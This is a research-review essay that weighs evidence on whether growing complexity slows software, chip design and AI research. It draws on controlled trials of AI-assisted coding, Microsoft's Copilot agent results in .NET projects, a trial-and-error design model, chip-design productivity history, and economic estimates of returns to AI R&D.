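*Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) measured more directly how easy AI-assisted code is to change. The experiment had 151 participants, nearly all professional developers. The first group added a feature to a Java program for finding recipes, some with AI tools and some without. The researchers then randomly assigned the resulting programs to new developers, who had to extend them without AI.

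The new developers took a median of 136 minutes to extend AI-assisted code and 173 minutes to extend code written without AI. Times varied so much that the difference was not statistically significant. For code from people who regularly used AI, the researchers' model estimated a range from 45% less time to 32% more. The trial therefore found no sign that AI assistance made code harder to extend, but it could not rule out a moderate slowdown.

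AI users more often cleaned up a tangled search function that they had to edit (72% against 46%), but also more often introduced new duplication (23% against 11%).

Like METR's trials, this experiment used random assignment, so it is better evidence about cause and effect than the studies of open-source projects. But it tested only one extension of a small program. If each AI-assisted change makes the next one slightly harder, the effect might not be noticeable until dozens of changes have been made. The experiment also took place in late 2024, before coding agents were common.

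### Ten months in the .NET runtime

Microsoft has tested an agent in a much larger program, the roughly 14-million-line runtime for its .NET programming platform. Between May 2025 and March 2026, its engineers had GitHub's Copilot agent open 878 pull requests. They merged 535, rejected or abandoned 253, and were still considering the rest. They later reversed three of the merged changes (0.6%), compared with 0.8% of other merged changes.

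The agent did badly at first, partly because it could not download the files it needed to build the program. After the team fixed this and wrote instructions, the share of the agent's completed pull requests that were merged rose from 38% to 69%. Microsoft credits this preparation for the increase, but the models also improved during those ten months, and the team learned which tasks to assign.

Microsoft also reported results for six other projects over the same period.

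| Project | Lines | Share of completed agent pull requests merged |
|---|---|---|
| .NET runtime | 14.2 million | 68% |
| Roslyn (compilers) | 9.5 million | 75% |
| ASP.NET Core | 2.7 million | 71% |
| Aspire | 2.3 million | 65% |
| EF Core | 1.8 million | 69% |
| .NET extensions | 543,000 | 80% |
| MCP C# SDK | 106,000 | 77% |

The two smallest projects had the highest rates, but the differences were modest. The .NET runtime is about 134 times as large as the smallest project, but its rate was only nine percentage points lower. An agent's chance of success therefore does not have to fall sharply as a program grows. However, engineers chose the tasks, and they may have given the agent easier ones in the programs they considered most difficult. Microsoft found that the agent was good at clearly specified changes and relatively poor at architectural decisions, whose effects can spread across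 a program.

People also did much of the work of making the agent's changes acceptable. They added their own commits to 52% of its merged pull requests, about five times as often as they helped with pull requests written by people. The low reversal rate therefore reflects the work of both the agent and its reviewers.

Reviewers' time became scarce, as in the Linux kernel. Stephen Toub, the engineer who led the port of GitHub's Copilot runtime, started nine pull requests from a phone during a flight. Toub estimated that they created five to nine hours of review work for colleagues. Three were still open a week later, and seven were eventually merged.

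### Would a maintainer accept the change?

Most of these results come from models that newer ones have surpassed. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0*, a more recent benchmark released in October 2026, grades whether a change is good enough for a project's maintainers to merge. Cognition sells a coding agent, Devin, so it has a commercial interest in how people evaluate such tools.

According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, which describes the previous version, an agent receives a copy of a real project and one issue to fix. It works alone, and its solution is checked against tests it has not seen and criteria written by maintainers. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* says the criteria cover the quality of the agent's tests, whether it made only necessary changes, and how well it followed the project's conventions. The developers who wrote the original tasks spent more than 40 hours on each.

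Version 2.0 has stricter criteria and larger tasks. Its reference solutions change 67% more files and 89% more lines on average than those in version 1.1, in codebases that are 25% larger.

| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% |
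| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% |

In November, Anthropic reported a score of 49.1% on version 2.0 for its newer model, Claude Fable 5.2.

A solution scores zero if it fails any essential criterion and otherwise earns points for the criteria it meets, so these scores are not the share of changes that maintainers would merge. For example, a model that passed the essential criteria on half the tasks and earned 91% of the points on those would score 45.5%.

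The two best models on version 1.1 lost about 10 points on version 2.0, while the other four lost 19 to 26. Larger tasks may separate models that had seemed almost equal on smaller ones. But Cognition made the grading stricter at the same time, so the scores don't show how much of the drop came from task size. The benchmark also grades each change separately, so it doesn't test whether good changes keep a program easy to extend. To test that, researchers would need to have the same agent build on its own accepted work many times.

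## Complexity in other engineered systems

Engineers who design cars, power stations and computer chips also find that changing one part can force changes in others. If complexity slows progress in these fields too, the problem is probably not unique to software.

### A model of trial and error

*The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) models a technology as a set of parts, each with its own cost. Changing a part alters its cost and the costs of the parts that depend on it, *d* parts in total. In each attempt, a designer picks a part at random, gives all *d* affected parts new random costs, and keeps the change only if their total cost falls.

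Suppose *d* is 1, so the parts don't affect one another, and each attempt to improve a part gives a new cost that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If the part now costs 0.1, about one attempt in ten will lower its cost. Once it costs 0.05, only about one in twenty will. Each halving of the cost therefore takes about twice as many attempts as the one before. In the long run, doubling the total number of attempts halves the cost.

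If *d* is 3, an attempt succeeds only if three random costs add up to less than the current total. When all three parts cost half as much, the chance of success is 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2, or an eighth, of what it was. Halving the cost therefore takes eight times as many attempts in total. In general it takes 2^*d* times as many, so cost falls in proportion to attempts^(−1/*d*).

| Parts affected by a change (*d*) | Increase in attempts needed to halve the cost | Fall in cost from 1,000 times as many attempts |
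|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2-fold | 1,000-fold |
| 2 | 4-fold | 32-fold |
| 3 | 8-fold | 10-fold |
| 10 | 1,024-fold | 2-fold |

The number of parts does not affect the exponent. A design with more parts improves more slowly at first, because the attempts are spread among them, but it eventually follows the same kind of curve. This resembles the growth of Linux drivers, where the links between parts seemed to matter more than total size.

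Progress slows even when *d* is 1, because good ideas become harder to beat, so a slowdown does not by itself show that interactions are the cause. The full model also includes a number γ to account for how hard individual parts are to improve. The chance of finding a part that costs less than *c* is proportional to *c*^γ, and the exponent becomes −1/(γ*d*).

In real designs, some parts affect many others and some affect few. Designers can make a part cheaper by changing either that part or another part that affects it, and its progress in the long run depends on which route is easier. The part that is hardest to improve, even by its easiest route, eventually accounts for most of the cost. If there is only one such bottleneck, the technology may hardly improve for a long time and then improve suddenly.

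### Testing the model

McNerney and colleagues showed that the costs of coal plants, ethanol, solar cells and transistors roughly followed power laws as production grew. Studies of other products often find that doubling total production cuts the cost by about 20%. In the McNerney model, this implies that γ*d* is about 3, where γ is the difficulty of improving each part and *d* is the number of parts each change affects. This could mean that each change affects three parts, or that the parts don't interact but are hard to improve. McNerney and colleagues proposed distinguishing these explanations by comparing technologies with different numbers of links between parts, but did not carry out the test.

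Basnet and Magee (2017), in *Artifact interactions retard technological improvement*, tried this with 27 technologies, whose performance improved by between 3% and 65% a year. They estimated interactions by counting six words in patents. They chose the six from 30 candidates, such as "prevent" and "undesirable", that often appeared where an inventor described one part or function interfering with another. Improvement rates correlated with the inverse of the word count (r = 0.56), as the model predicts.

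That correlation would account for about 31% of the variation in improvement rates. The word count is a crude measure, since inventors also use such words for problems unrelated to interactions, and slow-moving fields may have more problems to describe. The study is moderate evidence that interactions slow progress, but it doesn't confirm the exact exponent.

Many of these technologies improved by a steady percentage each year. A model in which progress slows is consistent with this if the number of attempts also grows. If attempts rise by 30% a year, costs eventually fall by 23% a year when *d* is 1 and by 8% when *d* is 3. Growing effort can thus hide diminishing returns, as growing numbers of contributors may have done in Linux.

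### Designers who can predict the result

The designer in the model tries changes blindly. McNerney and colleagues acknowledged that an intelligent designer "should be able to do better" by using knowledge of science and earlier designs. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) similarly objects that such models leave out the exchange of ideas between science and technology.

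How much intelligence helps depends on whether it lets a designer make more attempts or rule out failures without building them. If *d* is 3, making ten times as many attempts lowers the cost only about 2.2-fold. A designer who can rule out 99 of every 100 failures without building them can consider 100 times as many designs with the same amount of building, which lowers the cost about 4.6-fold. But the designer still has to consider eight times as many designs each time to halve the cost, even if most of them exist only on a computer.

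A designer who adjusts the current design instead of replacing parts at random might avoid this pattern. Suppose one adjustment in five works and cuts the cost by 1%, however good the design already is. Cost then falls by the same percentage for every hundred attempts, at least until it nears a physical limit. Real engineers are probably between the two cases, because they understand much of what they change but still run into surprises.

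Reducing *d* can help even more than increasing speed. If a redesign cuts the number of affected parts from ten to three, halving the cost takes 8 times as many attempts instead of 1,024 times as many. Information hiding is meant to achieve this in software. The model keeps the links between parts fixed, so it leaves out this kind of redesign, which is one of the main things a good designer can do.

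### How chip designers kept up

Chip design is a useful comparison because chips have grown enormously and their designers now write much of the design as code. According to *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (2014), Carver Mead and Lynn Conway in the 1980s formalised a way of arranging circuits on a regular grid, which let programs do the layout. Engineers also built libraries of standard cells, ready-made circuits for simple operations. A designer can write in a hardware description language that a circuit adds two numbers, and software chooses and connects the cells.

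For a while it seemed this would not be enough. Spencer and Seitz (1997), in *Engines of Progress*, reported that chip complexity was growing by about 60% a year and designers' productivity by about 20%. If both trends had continued, a leading chip would have needed 18 times as many designers after ten years. SEMATECH, an industry research group, gave a lower estimate of 40% a year for manufacturing capability in 1997, which would still have meant almost five times as many designers.

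Productivity seems to have grown faster than either forecast assumed. ITRS's *Design* (2001), part of the semiconductor industry's planning roadmap, reports estimates of how many logic gates (the basic building blocks of digital circuits) one designer could complete in a year.

| Year | New method | Gates per designer per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Designing in a hardware description language | 4,000 |
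| 1993 | In-house automatic layout | 5,550 |
| 1995 | Engineers who handle several stages of a design | 9,090 |
| 1997 | Reuse of small blocks | 40,000 |
| 1999 | Reuse of large blocks | 56,000 |
| 2001 | Integrated tools from description to layout | 91,000 |

Output per designer rose 23-fold in 11 years, or about 33% a year. Reusing blocks accounted for a roughly sixfold gain and the other methods for less than fourfold. These figures are uncertain, because a Japanese working group's estimates for 1999 were six to twelve times as high. ITRS also calculated that a chip for a handheld computer cost $15 million to design in 2001 and would have cost $342 million without the new methods. That calculation used the same productivity figures, so it is not separate evidence.

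### Did the productivity gap close?

Foster's *Why the design productivity gap never happened* (2013) argued that the semiconductor industry never felt the effects of the gap SEMATECH had warned about. Siemens' *Out of the verification crisis* attributes this to better automation and a market in reusable designs, and reports that the average peak number of design engineers on a project rose by only 32% between 2007 and 2020.

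Other writers think the gap persists. *Workshops on Extreme Scale Design Automation (ESDA) Challenges and Opportunities* (2020) describes a widening gap between the physical capacity of chips and the ability of design tools to use it. Design & Reuse's *The rise and fall of productivity* argues that productivity is rising in absolute terms but falling relative to complexity, because teams keep growing.

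Some of this disagreement comes from counting transistors, which has much the same drawback as counting lines of code. *Epiphany-V* (2016) describes a chip with 4.5 billion transistors and only one full-time designer, helped by a few contractors. But the chip has 1,024 processors. If they are identical and contain nearly all the transistors, the designer designed only about 4.4 million transistors and copied them. Companies can therefore fill larger chips without designing proportionally more. The gap may have led to more repetition instead of unfinished chips, in which case both sides would be partly right.

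Foster (2017), in *Trends in Functional Verification*, reports a much larger gain in design productivity, five orders of magnitude since 1985. That figure compares the number of transistors produced with the number of electronic engineers. Making a million copies of a chip raises it without more design work, so it is a poor measure of how hard chips are to design.

### Checking takes about half the time

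Reuse and automatic layout did less to reduce the work of verification, or checking that a design behaves as intended. In 2001, the ITRS already reported twice as many verification engineers as designers on microprocessor teams. Across all kinds of chips, the average peak number of verification engineers on a project rose by 143% between 2007 and 2020 and overtook the number of designers.

Foster warned in 2013 that verification effort was growing at a "double exponential" rate, meaning that even its growth rate was rising exponentially. The staffing figures show a less extreme rise of 143% over 13 years, or about 7% a year. The share of project time spent on verification has also been fairly steady. It was 49% in 2007 and 56% in 2012, according to Siemens, and still roughly half in Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026). But staffing figures leave out the computers that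 run the tests, so total effort may have grown much faster.

*The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (Siemens EDA, 2026) reports that 5% of chip projects worked the first time they were manufactured, down from 14.4% in 2024. The rest needed at least one respin, in which engineers correct the design and have the chip made again. The 2026 survey covered 320 people, so 5% is about 16 of them. Many worked on processors and AI accelerators, which may be harder to get right than the average chip. Siemens also sells verification tools, so it may benefit from reporting a high failure rate.

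Siemens EDA suggests that faults increasingly come from interactions among hardware, software, power and security, but says the survey can't establish the cause. The explanation is plausible because a reused block arrives already tested but can still fail when engineers combine it with others. Testers of large programs face the same difficulty when the number of possible states grows faster than the program.

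### AI tools for chip design

By 2026 AI was common in chip verification but rarely handled the whole process. Siemens EDA's *AI in Functional Verification* (2026) reports that 82.8% of 604 participants used it beyond trials, but only 9.0% had integrated it broadly. Most used it for tasks such as finding the cause of faults and writing tests. The survey's definition of AI included older machine-learning methods.

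The main makers of chip-design software, Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens, now sell AI agents. Downing (2026) notes in *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* that these agents all still depend on older tools. In October, OpenAI and Synopsys announced a specialised model to operate such tools (Uko, 2026, *OpenAI and Synopsys partner to build "GPT-Synopsys" for autonomous chip design*).

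Agents can already design a small processor by themselves. *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) describes an agent that turned a 219-word specification into a complete layout in 12 hours. The design could run at 1.48 GHz and was about as fast as a low-end Intel processor from 2011. The agent could check its work against an existing simulator for the same instruction set, much as Anthropic's agents checked the new Messages API against the old one. A designer of a new kind of chip may have no comparable reference to check against.

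*Design Conductor 2.0* (2026) reports that the first version reasoned poorly about architecture and timing and needed very precise specifications. The second version designed an accelerator for running AI models in 80 hours. Neither project shows how well agents would design a chip with billions of transistors and many different blocks.

As with the Messages API, speeding up one stage may not shorten a whole project much. In *Between Spark and Silicon*, Wang (2026) notes that Synopsys reported producing a checked design description up to 50 times as fast, but only for selected work. Wang proposes measuring the time until engineers accept a change, and asks how much of the previous checking each change makes obsolete.

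### Where chips differ from software

Basnet and Magee summarise Daniel Whitney's argument that chips are easier to divide into independent parts than many other machines because they process information at very low power. Engineers can design a circuit so that the next one draws almost no power from it, and it then behaves much the same whatever they connect to it. To deliver power efficiently, a car's engine has to suit the parts it drives. It also produces heat and vibration that affect nearby parts, and limits on weight and space encourage engineers to give one part several jobs.

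Software should be at least as easy to divide as a chip, since its modules also exchange information and have no weight or shape. Much of the coupling between them is therefore a design choice. The exceptions include coupling caused by shared limits on speed and memory, and by requirements that inherently involve many modules.

Chips become harder to divide into independent parts as they shrink. ITRS lists effects that engineers could once ignore, such as interference between neighbouring wires and small differences between transistors. In Wang's example, a one-line change to a signal that many parts of a chip use can move components and alter timing across the chip, even if the code looks well organised. Software modules can also affect each other when they compete for memory or processor time, but they usually don't interfere just because they are close together.

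Mistakes are also slower and more expensive to fix in hardware. A software company can often release a fix within hours, while a chip company may need new masks, the patterns used to print circuits, and another round of manufacturing. If each round takes 12 weeks and a chip needs three, manufacturing takes 36 weeks, however fast the designers are. Getting the chip right the first time would save 24 of those weeks, so better predictions can help more than faster design. Wang points out that this is a difference of degree. Some safety-critical software is also expensive to replace, and engineers can reprogram certain chips after installing them.

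## Which of these limits would an AI designer share?

A chip company whose designers were all copies of one AI model would not have to train newcomers, but it would still have to wait for the factory, even if the designers worked instantly. The table sorts the limits from the earlier cases by whether they come from people, apply to any finite designer, or come from the outside world.

| Source | Limit | Example | Would an AI designer share it? |
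|---|---|---|---|
| People | Small working memory, slow reading | Nobody could keep the whole seL4 proof in their head. | Much less |
| People | Training and turnover | New programmers delayed OS/360. | Only if it forgets between sessions |
| People | Wages | Porting Bun by hand would have taken three engineers a year. | Much less |
| Any finite designer | Interactions among parts | Some pairs of kernel files failed only together. | Yes |
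| Any finite designer | Finite context | Carlini's compiler was about a million tokens long. | Yes, but in larger programs |
| Any finite designer | Unclear requirements | WyCash's team learned what customers needed after releasing it. | Yes |
| Any finite designer | No general way to predict what programs do | No checker can decide every question about every program. | Yes |
| The world | Waiting for users, hardware or live traffic | Some API requests may arrive only at the end of the month. | Yes |

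AI models can have human limits in another form. Carlini's 16 agents each went through about nine sessions a day and remembered nothing from one to the next. A firm that replaced its whole staff that often would get very little done, but the agents could keep working because they quickly read the notes from earlier sessions. They still lost any information the notes left out.

The limit on predicting what programs do is mathematical. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Henry Rice later extended this to every question about program behaviour that has different answers for different programs. Suppose a checker could always determine whether a program will ever delete a customer's record. A programmer could then take any program that deletes no records and write a new one that runs it and then deletes a record. The new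 program would delete a record only if the original stopped, so the checker could be used to determine whether any such program stops, which Turing's proof rules out.

The theorem applies to designers of any intelligence, but they can still prove things about particular programs, and they can restrict themselves to programs they know how to check. Rust's compiler does something similar when it rejects code it can't show to be safe, even if some of that code would have worked. The theorem is therefore weak evidence that large programs must become harder to change.

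Waiting can limit a designer's speed without causing a complexity brake. If a team spends 10 days of a 100-day project waiting for live traffic, a designer that worked instantly would still need those 10 days. But the wait may still be 10 days for a later project in a larger program. Unclear requirements may work the same way, if customers take about as long to explain the hundredth feature as the tenth. Interactions are the shared limit most likely to get worse as a program grows.

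### Could a better designer avoid interactions?

The best argument that complexity would keep slowing an AI designer is that the parts of a program interact no matter who designs it. A designer with a better memory will probably attempt larger programs, and may then run into the same difficulty. In SlopCodeBench, better prompts made the agents' code start out cleaner, but it still got worse at about the same rate.

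However, designers choose many of the links between parts. Linux's drivers multiplied without affecting one another much, and in McNerney's model of technological progress, the number of parts that each change affects matters more than the total number of parts. An AI designer that could restructure a program with little effort might keep the number affected by each change low, though current agents do not reliably do this by themselves.

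AI models have recently improved much faster than the telephone switch's code decayed, which people who doubt that these limits would slow AI progress can also cite as evidence. But the models improved partly because companies spent more on computers and researchers. Predicting what would happen if AI models did the research themselves requires knowing how much improvement a given increase in effort brings.

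### A formula for the dispute

Economists who study research often use a simple model of technological progress. Leaving out a constant, the growth rate of a technology is

*R*^*a* / *A*^*b*

where *R* is research effort and *A* is the level the technology has reached. The exponent *a* measures how much extra effort helps. It is less than 1 if, for example, extra researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent *b* measures how quickly further progress gets harder. If *a* is 1 and *b* is 0.5, doubling the effort doubles the growth rate, but a fourfold improvement in the technology halves it.

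If AI models do all the research on a fixed number of computers, effort may grow in proportion to *A*, because better models do more research with the same hardware. The growth rate is then proportional to *A*^(*a* − *b*), so progress accelerates only if *a*/*b* is greater than 1. Whenever *b* is positive, there is a complexity brake, because each percentage gain takes more effort than the last, but better models may add enough effort for progress to accelerate anyway.

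For *A* to grow at a constant percentage rate, *R* must grow in proportion to *A*^(*b*/*a*). In Turski's inverse-square model of software, each release adds *E*/*S*² modules to a program of size *S*. Dividing by *S* gives a growth rate of *E*/*S*³, so *a* is 1, *b* is 3 and *a*/*b* is 1/3. Effort *E* must therefore grow as the cube of size for the program to grow exponentially. The table compares this with two milder cases.

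| Cost of adding a module | *a*/*b* | Effort needed for the same percentage growth at twice the size | Percentage growth at twice the size if effort only doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 2 times | Unchanged |
| Proportional to size, as in the tightly coupled shop | 1/2 | 4 times | Half |
| Proportional to size squared, as in Turski's model | 1/3 | 8 times | A quarter |

The ratio is only 1 even when every module takes the same effort to add, so if *A* meant size, progress could accelerate only if modules took less effort to add. But size doesn't measure capability, since a programmer who replaces a slow method with a better one may double a program's speed while deleting code.

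If a program's capability grew as size to the power *k*, the ratio for capability would be *k* times the ratio for size. With *k* equal to 4, even Turski's model would give 4/3, which is enough for acceleration. Nobody knows what *k* is for AI software, or whether such a simple relationship exists. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI capability has units of equal size, so the same progress can seem to speed up on one scale and slow down on another.

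Turski's model also measures time in releases rather than years. In the earlier example, growing from 1,000 to 4,000 modules takes about 210 releases. That is about 52 years at four releases a year, but about five years for a designer who can put the same effort into each of 40 releases a year.

### Estimates for chess engines and other software

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that predictions of an intelligence explosion depend on "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much an AI would gain by using its improved abilities to improve itself again. He considered evidence from human evolution, computer chips and chess programs. He thought human evolution was hard to reconcile with steeply diminishing returns, because natural selection had continued to produce more capable brains.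 But evolution does not have to understand a design or keep its documentation up to date, so it is an uncertain guide to software. Yudkowsky proposed that each side of the debate write down its assumed returns so that people could test them against history.

The research group Epoch AI attempted such a test for software in *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* Its best-supported estimate is for the chess engine Stockfish. The researchers measured progress by how much less computing time newer versions needed to play equally well, and effort by the number of tests that developers ran on proposed changes. They estimated *a*/*b* at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. A 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.54 to 1.12, so the true ratio could be above or below 1.

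At 0.83, progress would slow, but much more gently than in Turski's model. If *a* is 1 and effort grows in proportion to efficiency, a tenfold improvement would reduce the growth rate to about 62% of its original level, compared with 1% in Turski's model. Stockfish's progress was also uneven. It jumped in 2020 when developers introduced neural networks, which suggests that a change of method can overcome difficulties that built up under the old one.

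Epoch AI also studied computer vision, reinforcement learning and two kinds of mathematical software. The median estimates were above 1 in all four fields, but not by a statistically significant amount. The researchers had only a single average growth rate for efficiency in each field, and they measured effort by counting authors on relevant papers. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses a ratio of 1.25 based on this work. It sets *a* to 0.4 and *b* to 0.32, so a tenfold improvement would raise the growth rate by only about 20%. *GATE* also treats *b* as uncertain by roughly a factor of ten, so the ratio could easily be below 1.

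Estimated returns for the whole US economy are much lower, about 0.32 in a study by Bloom and colleagues and 0.25 in Epoch AI's replication. If software had the same returns, AI research on a fixed number of computers would slow down sharply.

All these figures depend on what counts as effort. If a program's efficiency grows by 30% a year while the number of people working on such programs grows by 40%, the ratio is about 0.75. If researchers count everyone in a broader field that grows by 15% a year, the ratio is about 2. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, warn that in practice every measure of effort may fail to explain the data significantly better than the assumption that effort has no effect.

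### How much can researchers do without more computers?

Research on AI also requires experiments. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* considers a model in which computing power accounts for two thirds of research input and labour for one third. If AI doubles the labour but computing power stays the same, research input rises by a factor of only 2^(1/3), or about 1.26. Progress would accelerate only if *a*/*b* were above 3, and a rough estimate for an AI lab is well below that.

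The limit could be even stricter. *Estimating the Substitutability between Compute and Cognitive Labor in AI Research* explains that if thinking can't substitute for experiments beyond a certain point, research effort has a ceiling no matter how many AI researchers there are. Better researchers can choose more useful experiments, but they can't run more than the lab has capacity for. More efficient software would relax this limit if it reduced the compute each experiment needs, though Epoch AI points out that the effect might be small.

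Past growth in computing power may also have made the estimated returns too high, because some improvements help mainly in large training runs. Tom Davidson, who studies AI progress at the research organisation Forethought, illustrates this with made-up numbers. Suppose a company triples its training compute and reaches a result that would have taken ten times the original compute with last year's methods. The new methods seem about 3.3 times as efficient, but they might be only 2.5 times as efficient at last year's scale.

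Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, expects the real bias to be small, because companies probably measure progress every few months, and compute grows less over such short periods. But the threshold is close enough that even a modest bias could matter. In the example, measured growth falls by about a quarter on a logarithmic scale, which would lower a ratio of 1.25 to 0.95.

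### Recent progress in AI

In December 2025 Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that algorithmic efficiency was growing about sixfold a year, meaning that developers needed about a sixth as much computing to reach the same capability as a year earlier. Calculating *a*/*b* also requires a figure for the growth of research effort. If effort doubled each year, the ratio would be log 6/log 2, or about 2.6. It would be about 1.3 if effort quadrupled and 0.78 if effort rose tenfold.

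Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, also attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms, but in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) he still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Large gains therefore don't always require record amounts of training computation, although they may still require many experiments.

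Much of the progress in AI doesn't come from writing larger programs. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, says modern AI comes mostly from the fairly simple process of training a model to predict a very large body of data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using methods and data from different years between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better model designs and training methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. A company can filter its data better without rewriting much of its software. But the software that prepares data and runs thousands of processors can still become tangled and slow down researchers' experiments.

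AI progress also seems to be speeding up. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) examined how well OpenAI's models predicted a fixed sample of the company's own code after the first stage of training. The models' errors, on a logarithmic measure, fell about seven times as fast from February 2026 as they had since 2022.

METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic and estimated that its models were improving at about twice their earlier pace. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and was 1.4 times when it included other companies' models. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance and was confident that growth in training compute did not explain it. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is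 Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR saw no strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check these conclusions.

The acceleration may also have been a one-off. In a November 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason at length, and that Anthropic's doubled in late 2025. On this reading, each company sped up once because of the same new method, and coding agents contributed little. This plausibly explains the trend at Anthropic, but it fits the OpenAI data that Cotra and Denain examined less well,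 because those measurements come from before the stage of training that teaches models to reason.

### What forecasters disagree about

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put considerable weight on METR's report. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI. Even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of that much acceleration by November at less than 4%. They now think AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

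Ege Erdil, who helped produce Epoch AI's estimates and now works at Google DeepMind, is more sceptical. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil gave a 10 to 20% chance that better AI software alone would set off a long, rapid feedback loop within three years, while Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project put the chance above 50%. Kokotajlo thinks that once AI has fully automated AI research, progress will probably accelerate a great deal and remove many of the limitations of current models. Erdil thinks there is too little evidence that a fixed supply of computers and data could support so much progress.

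One reason people doubt that AI research can be automated at all is that someone first has to define a measure of success that models can't game, much as a programmer has to specify what a program should do. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, replies that AI research already has good measures, such as how well a model predicts unfamiliar text or how quickly it masters a new video game. Unclear requirements are therefore less of a problem in AI research than in products such as WyCash, though a model could improve on these measures without becoming better at everything people want.

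Even if *a*/*b* is above 1, acceleration can't continue forever. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* assumes that, after AI has automated AI research, software could become between a million and 10 quadrillion times as efficient before reaching its limits. At tenfold growth a year, that would take 6 to 16 years, but it might take much less time if research accelerated.

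*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) concludes that diminishing returns probably wouldn't prevent one, but that the data are limited and the evidence on computing power is mixed. Companies could help settle the question by publishing how their newest methods perform at older scales, as Davidson suggests. They could also randomly assign different amounts of computing power to research teams, which would show more directly how much extra thinking helps when the number of experiments stays the same.
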